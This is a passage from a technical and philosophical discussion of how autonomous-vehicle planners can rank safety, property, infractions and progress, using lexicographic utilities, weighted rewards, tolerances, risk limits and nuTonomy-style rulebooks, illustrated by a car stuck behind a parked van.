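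Hausner's theorem gives no indication of how many entries the list needs. Shakerinava and colleagues identify a simple case in which the answer is two. They assume that one outcome is infinitely bad, for instance that the car kills someone, and call every outcome that is not equally bad safe. Their *Safety First* axiom covers any two lotteries p and q over safe outcomes and any probability ε above zero:

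(chance ε of the unsafe outcome, otherwise p) is worse than q

The car must choose q even if p is the best possible drive, q is a ten-hour wait behind a van, and ε is one in a trillion. Continuity still holds among safe outcomes, so the car can trade scraped mirrors against delay at a finite exchange rate. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* contains an earlier theorem of the same type, with continuity inside one set of outcomes and incomparably strong preferences outside it.

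Under these assumptions, each outcome has a two-part utility. A safe outcome o gets (0, u′(o)), where u′ is an ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome gets (−1, 0). The first part of a lottery's expected utility is then minus the probability of the unsafe outcome. At the van, it is −1 in 100 million for waiting and −1.5 in 100 million for squeezing past, so waiting ranks higher. The second part counts only when two options are equally safe.

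A drive is a sequence of events, so the researchers add an axiom of *memorylessness*. Past events do not affect how the agent ranks possible futures, except that some events are terminal, meaning that nothing after them makes any difference. The utility of an event e followed by a future τ is then

- (−1, 0) if e is unsafe
- (0, r(e)) if e is safe and terminal
- (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ)) × r(e) + γ(e) × u₂(τ)) otherwise

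where r(e) is the reward for the event, γ(e) is a multiplier that works like a discount factor, and u₁ and u₂ are the two parts of the utility of the future.

Suppose the car earns 2 points on a stretch of road and then reaches a junction, where it kills someone with probability 0.1 and otherwise earns 5 points. The utility of the junction is (−0.1, 0.9 × 5) = (−0.1, 4.5). With γ(e) = 1, the utility of the whole drive is (−0.1, 0.9 × 2 + 4.5) = (−0.1, 6.3). The factor 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the rest of the drive is safe, so the 2 points already earned count only in drives that end safely. Under the CARLA reward function described earlier, by contrast, a car that crashes halfway keeps about 500 points.

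The two-part utility does not fully fit road deaths because it gives every unsafe outcome the same value, so a crash that kills ten people is no worse than one that kills one. It also treats unsafe events as terminal, so a car that has hit one pedestrian gains nothing by avoiding the next. A designer can avoid both problems with the paper's more general theorem, which allows lists of any length. The first entry could then be −1 for each death, and the drive would continue after a crash.

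Shakerinava and colleagues prove that under strict priority, as with ordinary rewards, every finite problem has a policy that is best from every starting state and involves no random choices. If a method instead maximises reward subject to a limit on risk, its best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the car starts.

The proof assumes discounting in every entry of the list, but the recursion above does not discount the chance of a death. For drives with a fixed maximum length, a planner can get the same guarantee by working backwards from the last step, if the policy can take account of the time left. Discounting deaths instead would, under strict priority, make the car sacrifice every lower-ranked aim just to delay a death by one minute.

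The researchers accept that strict priority suits only aims that nobody would trade off, and that such aims may be uncommon in practice. They add that a single reward may be enough for a specific task in a known, fixed environment.

### A reward that preserves the ranking

Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, constructed a single reward of this kind. Their planner has N rules in order of importance. For each candidate trajectory, rule i has a *robustness* ρ_i, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks the rule. The function step(ρ_i) is 1 for a satisfied rule and 0 for a broken one. The reward is

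R = sum over i from 1 to N of [ a^(N−i+1) × step(ρ_i) + ρ_i / N ]

where a is any number above 2 and each robustness lies between −a/2 and a/2. The powers of a are the weights of the rules. The small remaining term, the average robustness, separates trajectories that satisfy the same rules.

To see why this works, let k be the most important rule that only one of two trajectories satisfies. That trajectory gains a^(N−k+1) points, while the other can gain at most a^(N−k) + … + a from the rules below k. Because a is greater than 2, this sum is smaller by at least a points. Any advantage the other trajectory has in average robustness is worth less than a, so it cannot make up the difference.

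With a = 3 and three rules, the weights are 27, 9 and 3. Suppose rule 1 forbids injuring people, rule 2 damaging property and rule 3 committing infractions. Leaving aside the average robustness, the eight possible results score as follows:

| Rules satisfied | Reward |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 39 |
| 1 and 2 | 36 |
| 1 and 3 | 30 |
| 1 only | 27 |
| 2 and 3 | 12 |
| 2 only | 9 |
| 3 only | 3 |
| none | 0 |

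Every result in which nobody is hurt scores higher than every result in which somebody is, because the weight on injury, 27, exceeds the other two combined, 9 + 3 = 12. When each trajectory's outcome is known in advance, these three modest weights reproduce strict priority exactly.

These weights fail badly for an agent that maximises expected reward. Suppose the agent can either break the property and traffic rules and certainly hurt nobody, which scores 27, or keep both rules and hurt somebody with probability p, which scores 12 + 27 × (1 − p) on average. The second option scores higher whenever p is below 12/27, so the agent accepts up to a 44 per cent chance of injuring somebody to avoid minor property damage and a traffic infraction. To lower that threshold to one in a million, the designer would have to raise the top weight from 27 to about 12 million.

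In their experiments, Veer and colleagues used six rules and a = 2.01, barely above the minimum. The top weight, for avoiding collisions, is then about 65.9, and the other five add up to about 63.3. Using this function as an expected reward would mean accepting a 96 per cent chance of a collision to satisfy the other five rules, and nearly a 50 per cent chance just to avoid crossing a solid line. The researchers did not use it that way, because they assumed that the other vehicles' movements were known in advance and left uncertain predictions to future work.

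In this setting the planner worked as intended. When a simulated car approached a stationary vehicle too fast to stop, it changed lanes across a dashed line. If another car blocked that lane, it crossed the solid line onto the shoulder. When it was slow enough to stop, it stopped and broke only the minimum-speed rule. As with waiting behind the van, it did this because progress ranked below the lane markings. Planning took about a tenth of a second, because the planner solved two optimisation problems instead of up to 2^N, one for each combination of N rules.

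Optimisation software needs a smooth function, so the planner replaces each step in the exact formula with a steep S-shaped curve. Close to the boundary between keeping and breaking a rule, this can reverse the ranking. In the paper's two-rule example, going from breaking the top rule by 0.01 to satisfying it by 0.01 adds only about 0.6 points, while going from clearly breaking the second rule to clearly satisfying it adds about 2 from its weight alone. A trajectory that narrowly breaks the top rule but clearly satisfies the second can therefore score higher than one that narrowly satisfies the top rule but clearly breaks the second. A designer can reduce this danger by setting the top rule more strictly than necessary, for example by demanding more clearance than the car needs.

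### How large a weight has to be

The weight needed to preserve strict priority under risk depends on how small the differences between options are. For a planner choosing from a finite set, let δ be the smallest nonzero difference between any two options in the expected top-ranked penalty, and let M be the largest difference in the total of the lower-ranked penalties. If the top weight is greater than M / δ, even the smallest improvement in the top-ranked penalty outweighs everything below it. The designer can repeat the calculation for each lower rank.

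In the van example, δ is 5 in a billion. With the earlier prices and a van that stays for eight hours, M, the gap between waiting and squeezing past, is 200.20. Dividing M by δ gives the 40 billion of the previous section. If the van stays for a week, the weight has to exceed a trillion. Because M grows with the delay, no single weight is large enough to make the car wait for every possible length of delay.

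The same reasoning applies to a learning agent with finitely many states and actions. It has finitely many deterministic policies, and one of these is always best for a discounted reward. A large enough weight therefore makes the best policy under a single reward the same as the best policy under strict priority.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because a weight that gives the best policy the highest score can still rank other policies wrongly. Suppose the car tosses a coin when it reaches the van to decide whether to wait or cross. With a fair coin, its chance of causing a death is 1.5 in 100 million, the same as for squeezing past. If the coin favours waiting even very slightly, strict priority ranks tossing it above squeezing past. A single number with a weight of 80 billion, which is enough to make waiting the best option, still ranks squeezing past higher until the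 coin's chance of waiting reaches about 70 per cent. Such errors matter because many learning agents try actions at random during training, and an objective that misranks random policies can steer them towards worse ones.

Finding a sufficient weight is also harder than it looks from the formula. To know δ, the designer has to know the chance of a death under every policy, which usually requires having already solved the problem. The weight then holds only for that problem, because on a new street the chance of a death may differ between two options by only one in a trillion.

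Very large weights cause numerical trouble as well. Many training programs store numbers in a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits. Near 40 billion, neighbouring numbers in this format are 4,096 apart, so adding a minute of delay to a return that includes one death does not change the stored number. Noise in an agent's learned values, covered in a later section, causes difficulties at much smaller weights.

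### Raising the weights during optimisation

When a rule's violation can take any value, such as the number of centimetres by which a car intrudes on a cyclist's space, two options can differ by as little as one likes. Then δ has no lower limit and no fixed weight is sufficient, even without any uncertainty. Penlington, Zanardi and Frazzoli (2024), in *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, respond by letting the weights grow while the planner searches. They work with rulebooks, sets of rules with a priority order, in the special case where the rules form a single ranked line. In that case a rulebook's comparison is lexicographic, as *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) points out. Their cost function is

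f(x, λ) = λ^N × r₀(x) + λ^(N−1) × r₁(x) + … + λ × r_N−1(x)

where x is a plan, r₀(x) is the degree to which it violates the most important rule, r₁(x) the degree to which it violates the next, and so on.

As λ grows, each rule increasingly outweighs all the rules below it. Suppose plan A violates the top rule by 0.001, while plan B does not violate it but violates the next rule by 5 more than A does. If the plans are otherwise equal, B has the lower cost only when λ is above 5,000. If A violated the top rule by only 0.000001, λ would have to be above 5 million. Some λ is large enough for any given pair of plans, but Penlington and colleagues acknowledge that a workable value may not exist for the whole problem, and that nobody knows it in advance. They assume that one exists and test the assumption on examples.

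One of their algorithms finds a solution for the current λ before raising it, which is slow. The other raises λ while the solver runs, which is faster but does not guarantee a solution at any particular λ. *Lexicographic Descent*, a later version of the paper, shows that the speed of the increase matters a great deal. In a small two-rule problem run from 10,000 starting points, the search reached the lexicographically best answer from only 2.5 per cent of them when λ grew by 10 per cent at every step. This rose to 73.5 per cent when λ grew by a constant amount, and to 100 per cent with a still slower increase. If the top rule becomes dominant too early, the lower rules can barely guide the search among plans that satisfy it.

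They also tried the method on traffic recorded by Waymo, with five ranked rules: avoid collisions, stay on the correct carriageway, obey the speed limit, arrive on time and keep to the lane. They compared it with the conventional way to apply strict priority, which needs no weights. The conventional method minimises violations of the top rule, then minimises violations of the next without making the first any worse, and continues down the list. In ordinary driving, the two methods tied in 117 of 150 scenarios. In two others, the conventional method settled on a poor solution for the carriageway rule, and the car left the road and stopped.

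The researchers built 15 variants of a scenario that resembles the van example. A traffic jam fills the car's lane and another vehicle cuts in ahead, while the lane to the left is free. Because arriving on time ranks above keeping to the lane, the car should move left. The new method did so in 14 variants and the conventional one in none. Penlington and colleagues also compared the two methods on each variant, treating differences of up to 0.001 in any rule as ties, and rated theirs better in 13.

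Over the 15 variants, the conventional method's mean violation of the collision rule is 0.000056, against 0.0038 for the new method. The rule applied to the van compares expected values and allows no tolerance, so the conventional method ranks higher on the first entry, and its failure to change lanes does not affect the ranking.

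## Small risks to life, tolerances and risk limits

Strict priority keeps the car behind the van because waiting has the lowest chance of a death. The same comparison applies before the car sets off, and there it seems to rule out driving altogether. The argument has three premises:

- Every trip carries some risk of killing someone.
- Strict priority compares that risk first, and the option with less of it wins, however badly it does on everything else.
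- A parked car carries less risk than a moving one.

If all three are true, a car under strict priority never starts a trip. At the average American rate given earlier, a 10 km trip has about a 1 in 12 million chance of causing a death, and arriving on time cannot outweigh that risk.

Philosophers have debated a general form of this argument for decades. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, directed it at moral theories that forbid some kinds of action whatever the consequences. In their example, a skier endangers several people's lives, and nobody knows whether he is doing so on purpose. A theory that absolutely forbids killing him if he means no harm also needs a threshold for how likely it must be that he means none before the prohibition applies. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the problem to every view on which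 one consideration outweighs any amount of another, such as a strict ranking of life above property. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, gives an example close to the car's. Most people would take a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache, but strict priority for life forbids it, because the drive might kill someone and the headache will not.

### Testing the premises

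Every trip carries some risk, but a planner can still calculate a risk of zero, as with Li and Okhrin's collision estimate. Under strict priority for human life, a car with such an estimate would drive only because the estimate is wrong, and a more accurate one would stop it from driving at all.

Driving can carry less risk to life than staying parked if the designer also counts deaths that result from not driving. The passenger may need a hospital, or may take an older and more dangerous car instead. To count those deaths, the planner would have to forecast what people do when the car stays parked, which is much harder than forecasting traffic. It would still have to choose the safest speed and route at every moment, even if cutting the risk by one in a trillion took an extra hour. Letting the passenger decide whether to set off does not help much, because the car could still pull over at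 the first safe place and stay there.

The weakest premise is that the planner must compare chances of a death before anything else. "Life ranks above property" is a claim about outcomes, so someone can believe that a death is worse than any number of dented doors and still deny that every tiny chance of a death is worse than any number of dented doors.

Huemer describes three ways to extend such a ranking to uncertain cases. If it applies to any chance above zero, the car can never drive. If it applies only when a death is certain, it will almost never affect an ordinary drive. If it applies above some threshold, the designer has to choose the threshold and deal with risks that each fall below it but add up. Huemer rejects all three and recommends giving a certain death a finite weight W, so that a chance p of a death has weight p × W. This is the same as the weighted sum, including its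 exchange rates. Huemer points out that W can be so large that only extreme circumstances outweigh it, and he sees no clear evidence in favour of making it infinite.

### A ceiling on lesser harms

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, reply that a strict ranking of outcomes is compatible with ordinary expected utility, which uses a single number. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, explains one way to combine the two, in which each further headache counts for less than the one before, so the total approaches a ceiling and never exceeds the value of a life.

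For the car, suppose a death costs 10 million points and n cases of property damage cost

10,000,000 × (1 − 0.9998ⁿ)

The first case of damage adds a penalty of 2,000 points, and the 5,001st adds about 736. The total never reaches 10 million points, the penalty for one death, so no amount of damage is as bad as one certain death. But a 1 in 100 million chance of a death has an expected penalty of only 0.1 points, while a 1 in 1,000 chance of a first case of damage has one of 2 points. The car will therefore accept that small extra risk to life to avoid the damage. If the penalties for delay and infractions have similar ceilings, the car will also drive rather than stay parked. A designer can train an agent on this objective in the usual way, provided that the state includes the number of cases so far.

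Deciding where to start counting damage is difficult. Suppose 100 million cars each face, once, the choice just described, and each counts only its own damage. They all accept the extra risk, so the fleet has on average one more death and 100,000 fewer cases of damage. The same formula gives one death a larger penalty than 100,000 cases of damage, so each car has followed the objective, but their combined result is worse under it. If the whole fleet shares one count instead, then after 100,000 cases the next one adds about four millionths of a point to the penalty. The owner of the next car gets almost no protection because other people's cars were damaged earlier. Martin Smith objects to ceilings because they place different values on the same harm to different people.

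Lee-Stronach acknowledges the counting problem and sketches a possible solution based on a principle from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. It involves comparing people's claims one at a time and disregarding any that are far weaker than a competing claim. A car owner's claim to an undamaged mirror would then not count when someone else's life was at stake. Lee-Stronach does not present this as a complete proposal, and a designer would still need to decide how small a risk to life must be before the owner's claim counts again.

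### Treating small differences as ties

A *tolerance* keeps the ranking but treats small differences as ties. The planner finds the lowest chance of a death among its options and keeps every option whose chance is within t of that minimum. It then compares the remaining options on the next aim, with a tolerance for that aim. Ranked aims in reinforcement learning go back at least to Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári in 1998. In 2015 Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib published an algorithm that allows each aim some slack, as Shakerinava and colleagues report.

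The table applies this to the van, in the order life, property, infractions, progress.

| Comparison | Tolerance | Options that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a death | 1 in 100 million | WAIT, SQUEEZE, CROSS |
| Chance of damage | 0.001 | WAIT, CROSS |
| Infractions | none | WAIT |
| Delay | – | not compared |

The car still waits as long as the van stays. Tolerances on life and property remove two reasons to wait, but driving on would mean crossing the line, which is an infraction, and avoiding infractions ranks above making progress.

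Most ways of getting the car moving have side effects. If the designer raises the tolerance for damage to 0.02, SQUEEZE passes the second comparison and is chosen for its shorter delay, so the car scrapes one van in fifty. If the designer tolerates one infraction, the car crosses the line, but it will also run a red light whenever the estimated risks are close enough. Ranking progress above infractions has the same effect, with no limit on the number of infractions. A written exception for stationary vehicles works better because it removes only the infraction at the van. CROSS then ties with WAIT on infractions and is chosen for its shorter delay.

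The size of a tolerance needs a justification. Lee-Stronach defends ignoring very small probabilities partly because real decision-makers have limited abilities, and notes that more capable agents might not need to ignore them. This defence is weaker for a car, because a computer can easily multiply by 1 in 100 million. Measurement error is a better reason for a tolerance. If a planner's estimates are only accurate to within 1 in 100 million, a smaller difference between two estimates isn't evidence that one option is safer, and a tolerance of that size stops the planner from acting on noise.

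### Cycles, thresholds and new evidence

Treating two risks as tied when they differ by less than a tolerance can produce odd results. Suppose the tolerance is 1 in 100 million and a car can pass some roadworks slowly, at medium speed or fast.

| Speed | Added chance of a death, per 100 million | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0 | 10 seconds |
| Medium | 0.8 | 5 seconds |
| Fast | 1.6 | none |

Medium beats slow because their risks count as equal and medium is quicker. Fast beats medium for the same reason. But slow beats fast because their risks differ by more than the tolerance. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, argues that attempts to put catastrophe first with ranked utilities either permit cycles like this one, lead to paralysis (as with the car that never leaves its parking space), or give extreme importance to the smallest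 possible difference in value.

A planner that compares every option with the safest one avoids the cycle. It rejects the fast option and chooses the medium one. But if it had not generated the slow option, it would have chosen the fast one, so its choice between the other two depends on whether it also considered the slow option, which it does not choose.

An absolute threshold, like the acceptable level of risk in Wongpiromsarn's rulebooks, avoids this too, because it does not depend on the other options. But the choice changes abruptly at the threshold. If the acceptable level is 2 in 100 million, the car may take any risk up to that level to save one second, but may not take a risk of 2.1 in 100 million to save an hour if a safer option is available.

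Martin Smith proposes another kind of threshold. His method drops every outcome less probable than the threshold, recalculates the probabilities of the rest, and then applies strict priority. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls the general strategy "discounting". Discounting makes the drive for painkillers permissible if the threshold is above the risk of a fatal crash. In the van case, a threshold of 1 in 10 million removes the deaths from all three options but not the damage, which has a chance of at least 1 in 10,000. The car then waits because waiting has the lowest chance of damage, so one threshold for every kind of harm is not enough.

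The planner also has to store the probabilities of outcomes it ignores. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that the road beyond the van is clear, a 0.99 per cent chance that it contains a distant car, and a 0.01 per cent chance that it contains a nearby motorcycle. With a threshold of 0.1 per cent, the planner ignores the motorcycle. If it then detects a headlight, the road is not clear, and the chance of a motorcycle rises to 1 per cent. A planner that had deleted the motorcycle would assign probability 1 to the distant car. Smith makes the same point with abstract outcomes, and recommends starting again from the full probabilities whenever new evidence arrives.

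The effect of a threshold for single outcomes also depends on how finely the planner divides them. If a car passes a crowd of 100 people and has a 0.5 in 100 million chance of killing each, a threshold of 1 in 100 million makes the planner ignore all of these deaths, although their total chance is 50 in 100 million. Smith warns that ignoring small risks can destabilise the whole method, and prefers to define negligible risks by how abnormal an outcome is, rather than how improbable. Smith's later paper, *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, answers three objections to this idea. A planner has no obvious measure of abnormality, so a designer who wants a threshold would do better to apply it to the total chance of a death.

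### Small risks add up

Even a threshold on the total applies to only one decision at a time. If a fleet performs a billion manoeuvres, each with a tolerated 1 in 100 million chance of a death, the expected number of deaths is ten, and the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 22,000.

The risk can also add up quickly within one trip. A planner that decides ten times a second makes 6,000 decisions in ten minutes. If each decision is allowed to add 1 in 100 million to the chance of a death, the trip can add 6 in 100,000, which is about 700 times the average American risk for 10 km. A designer should therefore set the tolerance for the whole trip and give each decision only a small share.

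A tolerance also implies a crude exchange rate between risk to life and other benefits, because it accepts the risk however small the benefit. If each of the billion manoeuvres saves one second, the fleet saves about 32 years of travel time, and ten people die. A weighted sum using the official American values from the earlier section would accept a 1 in 100 million risk of death only if the manoeuvre saved one passenger at least 23 seconds.

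Huemer's main objection to thresholds is that two actions can each be permissible, whether or not someone performs the other, yet be impermissible together because their combined risk exceeds the threshold. Applying the threshold to everything an agent does would avoid this problem, but it would also prohibit nearly any system of criminal justice. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the threshold, they would almost certainly convict someone innocent over millions of trials. The result also depends on whose actions are counted together. A jury might need stronger evidence because its members had already convicted someone else, and a car might have to wait behind a van in December because the rest of its fleet had used up the year's risk allowance by November.

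Another repair is to limit the risk to each potential victim. If the risk from a billion manoeuvres is spread evenly over 100 million people, each has a 1 in 10 million chance of dying. That may well be acceptable to each of them, although about ten will die. Huemer objects that such a rule ignores how many people are at risk. He imagines a soldier with a limit of 10 per cent per innocent person. The rule forbids a 10.1 per cent chance of killing one innocent person, but permits destroying a city of a million if the soldier picks it at random from ten. For a car with a limit of 1 in 100 million per person, the rule would permit a crash with a 0.99 in 100 million chance of killing all 50 passengers of a bus, but forbid one with a 1.01 in 100 million chance of killing a single cyclist. Limits for individuals can prevent unfair concentrations of risk, but they need to be combined with a limit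 on the total risk.

### Limiting the expected total

A *risk limit* caps the expected total of a harm and lets the agent optimise everything else within the cap. Let G be the return from everything except deaths, D the number of deaths and c the limit. The problem is to find the policy that achieves

the highest E[G], subject to E[D] ≤ c

where E means the expected value. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. Shakerinava and colleagues compare it with a penalty and with strict priority on a simple task, in which an agent has to reach a target and the shortest path runs through an unsafe region. Strict priority leads the agent round the region, while the penalty in their example leads it partly through. A limit of zero gives the same path as strict priority, and a looser limit can give the shorter one. On a real road no policy has zero risk, so a limit of zero would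 leave the car with no permissible policy, whereas strict priority would still choose the safest.

Training methods usually turn the limit into a penalty by means of the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = E[G] − λ × (E[D] − c), with λ ≥ 0

Here π is the policy, and λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is a penalty in points per death. The term λ × c is the same for every policy, so for a fixed λ the agent simply maximises the expected value of G − λD, an ordinary weighted sum. The training program then adjusts λ after each round:

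new λ = max(0, λ + α × (E[D] − c))

where α is a small step size. If the agent exceeds the limit, the penalty rises. If it is below the limit, the penalty falls, though never below zero. Li and Okhrin trained EthicAR in this way, with estimated risk in place of deaths.

A designer who sets a limit chooses the amount of harm, and this determines the exchange rate, whereas a fixed weight sets the exchange rate directly and so determines the amount of harm. Suppose the law lets the car cross the line at the van, the van will leave in five minutes, and the limit is 1.5 deaths per 100 million encounters. The other costs are priced as before.

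| Policy | Deaths per 100 million | Other costs | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAIT | 1 | 2.70 | yes |
| SQUEEZE | 1.5 | 40.00 | yes |
| CROSS | 2 | 0.40 | no |
| Toss a fair coin between WAIT and CROSS | 1.5 | 1.55 | yes |

Crossing every time exceeds the limit, and waiting every time leaves part of the allowance unused. The coin toss has the lowest penalty within the limit, so the best policy under a limit may have to randomise.

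WAIT and CROSS have equal total penalties when λ is 230 million points per death. With a smaller λ the car always crosses, and with a larger one it always waits. If the van will stay for ten minutes, this break-even value rises to 480 million, because the car must now wait longer for the same reduction in risk. During training, λ may oscillate around the break-even value while the agent alternates between the two actions. The agent can then meet the risk limit on average over training, while the policy the designer saves at the end crosses every time and exceeds the limit.

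Tossing a coin is hard to defend to the people affected, because two identical cars could treat the same van differently for no reason that either passenger could check. Preferring the coin toss also violates independence, the axiom about mixtures from the previous section. CROSS breaks the limit, so it ranks below WAIT. Independence then requires any mixture of the two to rank below WAIT, but a mixture that stays within the limit ranks above it. Shakerinava and colleagues, citing earlier work by Bowling and others, note that limits violate both independence and continuity, while strict priority violates only continuity.

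They trace both the need to randomise and the dependence on the starting point to this difference. For example, suppose a limit of 2.5 in 100 million covers a whole trip. A car that starts in the north reaches the van by a quiet road with a risk of 0.5 in 100 million, so it can cross the line and stay within the limit. A car that starts in the south has to pass a dangerous junction with a risk of 1.5, so it has to wait. The van, the road and the oncoming traffic are the same for both cars, so an engineer would need to know a car's route to judge whether it acted correctly at the van.

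A limit also gives the agent no reason to reduce harm below it. If the limit is 2.5 at the van itself, crossing is always permissible and λ falls to zero. The car would then take any risk up to 2.5 to save a single second, even if a slightly slower path were ten times as safe. Designers can prevent this by keeping an ordinary penalty for risk alongside the limit, much as Geisslinger and colleagues did in their planner. They must then choose an exchange rate again, but the limit protects against the worst results of a bad choice.

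### A limit from human crash rates

The rate at which human drivers kill people is an obvious source for c. Koopman and Widen's figures, taken from official sources of 2022 and 2023, work out to 8.4 deaths per 100 million trips of 10 km in the United States and 3.2 in Britain. They also cite several views on how much safer than human drivers automated vehicles should be. A report by Kalra and Groves popularised the idea that 10 per cent safer is enough. Liu and colleagues found that people might tolerate vehicles four to five times as safe as a human driver, but that broad acceptance would require a hundredfold improvement.

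| Standard | Deaths per 100 million trips of 10 km |
|---|---|
| American average | 8.4 |
| 10 per cent safer | 7.6 |
| Four to five times as safe | 1.7 to 2.1 |
| A hundred times as safe | 0.08 |

These standards would lead to very different behaviour at the van. Under the American average, crossing the line uses about a quarter of the trip's allowance. If the car has to be four to five times as safe, crossing uses nearly all of the allowance or exceeds it. Under the strictest standard, even waiting uses twelve times the allowance, so no policy can meet the limit on a trip where the car encounters the van. The designer would have to average the limit over many trips, most of them without a van, or specify what the car should do when it cannot comply.

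The average human driver is also a poor standard for any particular trip. The American average includes drunk drivers, snow, dangerous country roads and cars about 12 years old. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest. A car that only had to match the average could still comply if it were considerably more dangerous than human drivers on a safe motorway. A fairer limit would vary with the road and the weather, and the designer would have to decide whether to leave drunk drivers out of the comparison.

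Better equipment can hide poor driving in the same comparison. Koopman and Widen describe an automated fleet that is 10 per cent safer than average only because all its cars have automatic emergency braking. The driving software might still be worse than a person driving the same car. They cite an analysis by Goodall in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11 per cent more crashes with it on than off, after adjustment. A limit based on human drivers in equally well-equipped cars would remove the equipment advantage from the comparison.

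A single limit on deaths also does not control who dies. An optimiser will take the permitted risk wherever it allows the most progress, which may be beside schools or on roads with many cyclists. Goodall, whom Koopman and Widen quote, doubts that people would accept a vehicle that saved 1,000 occupants and killed 100 more pedestrians. The designer can set a separate limit for each group, each with its own multiplier.

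Deaths are too rare to show quickly whether a fleet meets a risk limit. A fleet would need to drive about 220 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is below the American average. Injuries and property damage give earlier evidence, but Koopman and Widen question how accurately these predict deaths. They also warn that one faulty software update could cause many severe crashes at once, so a good record under one version may not apply to the next.

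In training, the limit applies to the simulator's estimate of risk, which may be far from the real rate, as EthicAR's was. The estimate therefore has to match real crash data before a designer can use an official figure, such as the human rate, as the limit.

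## Partial orders over many rules: rulebooks

The van example uses only four aims, but good driving involves many more rules. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving car company nuTonomy estimated in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) that covering driving in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including rarely needed ones such as not scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs, and few designers could say which rule matters more in every pair.

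A *rulebook* is a set of rules with an order of priority that may leave some pairs of rules unranked. nuTonomy's software used rulebooks of about 15 rules for driving in a limited area.

### Rules as measures of violation

Each rule is a function that assigns an outcome zero if it complies and a higher number the more severe the violation. An outcome is a complete course of events, including the movements of everyone near the car. No outcome is forbidden, because a car with only bad options still has to pick the least bad one.

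Censi and colleagues discuss three ways to measure violations of a 45 km/h speed limit. Suppose a car finishing an overtaking manoeuvre can exceed the limit either for four seconds, reaching 50 km/h, or for two seconds, reaching 65 km/h.

| Measure | Four seconds, up to 50 km/h | Two seconds, up to 65 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for any speeding | 1 | 1 |
| Seconds above the limit | 4 | 2 |
| Seconds × highest excess speed | 20 | 40 |

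A measure that only flags whether the car sped gives it no reason to slow down once it has exceeded the limit. The other two measures do give it a reason, but they rank the options differently.

For unavoidable collisions with people, the paper suggests measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian and the two move off together, the pedestrian gains about 0.07 kJ at 5 km/h and 6.6 kJ at 50 km/h. Unlike the car's total kinetic energy, this measure is zero when the car hits a haystack. But passengers lose kinetic energy when their car hits a wall, and a literal implementation would record no harm to them. The rule should therefore count energy lost as well as gained.

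### Comparing outcomes when some rules are unranked

Under a rulebook, outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if a higher-ranked advantage makes up for every disadvantage of x. In symbols:

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ ranked above r with r′(x) < r′(y)

Outcomes x and y are *incomparable* if x does worse on one rule, y does worse on another, and the rulebook neither ranks these two rules nor contains a higher rule that determines which outcome is better. They are not tied, because a tie requires equal violations of every rule.

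The paper's main example is close to the van in the lane. A car approaches an obstacle and has four possible trajectories.

| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stays behind | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b: passes within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | longer than a |
| c: passes outside the lane | 0 | 1 | 0 | longer than b |
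| d: passes outside the lane, by a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

The rule against blockage ranks highest and the rule against long paths ranks lowest. The lane-keeping and clearance rules rank between them and are not ranked against each other. Trajectory b is better than a because avoiding the blockage outweighs the extra length. Although trajectory c leaves the lane, it is also better than a, and it is better than d because it is shorter. Trajectories b and c are incomparable because b violates the clearance rule and c violates the lane-keeping rule.

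In the van example, a is WAIT, b is SQUEEZE and c is CROSS. Waiting is now the worst of the three, whereas strict priority kept the car behind the van. The blockage rule also has fewer side effects than ranking all progress above infractions. A red light delays the car without blocking its path, so the car gains nothing under the rule by driving through it. The designer still has to define "obstacle" carefully, because a car that counted a queue at traffic lights as an obstacle would try to overtake the queue.

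The example contains no rule about risk to life. If the designer added one at the top and compared exact probabilities of a death, the planner would choose WAIT again. Ranking blockage above lane-keeping gets the car moving only if the safety rules above it are tied. They are tied when the planner predicts a single outcome for each trajectory and no predicted outcome includes a collision, or when every risk is below an acceptable level.

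Censi and colleagues see incomparable outcomes as useful freedom for whoever builds the car. In the case of the van, this freedom is substantial because the builder can decide whether the car squeezes past or crosses the line. nuTonomy ran its planner with both rankings of lane-keeping and clearance. When lane-keeping ranked higher, the car stayed in its lane but passed a stationary vehicle too closely. When the order was reversed, it crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room.

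### Fault as a separate rank

In another of the paper's examples, a car is going too fast to stop before it reaches an obstacle. It can either hit the obstacle or cross a double solid line into an empty lane. The car crosses the line because the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing it.

If an oncoming vehicle occupies the other lane, crossing also ends in a collision. For this case the paper uses two collision rules. The higher-ranked rule covers collisions that would be the automated car's fault, and the lower-ranked rule covers collisions caused by somebody else. The car therefore stays in its lane and hits the obstacle.

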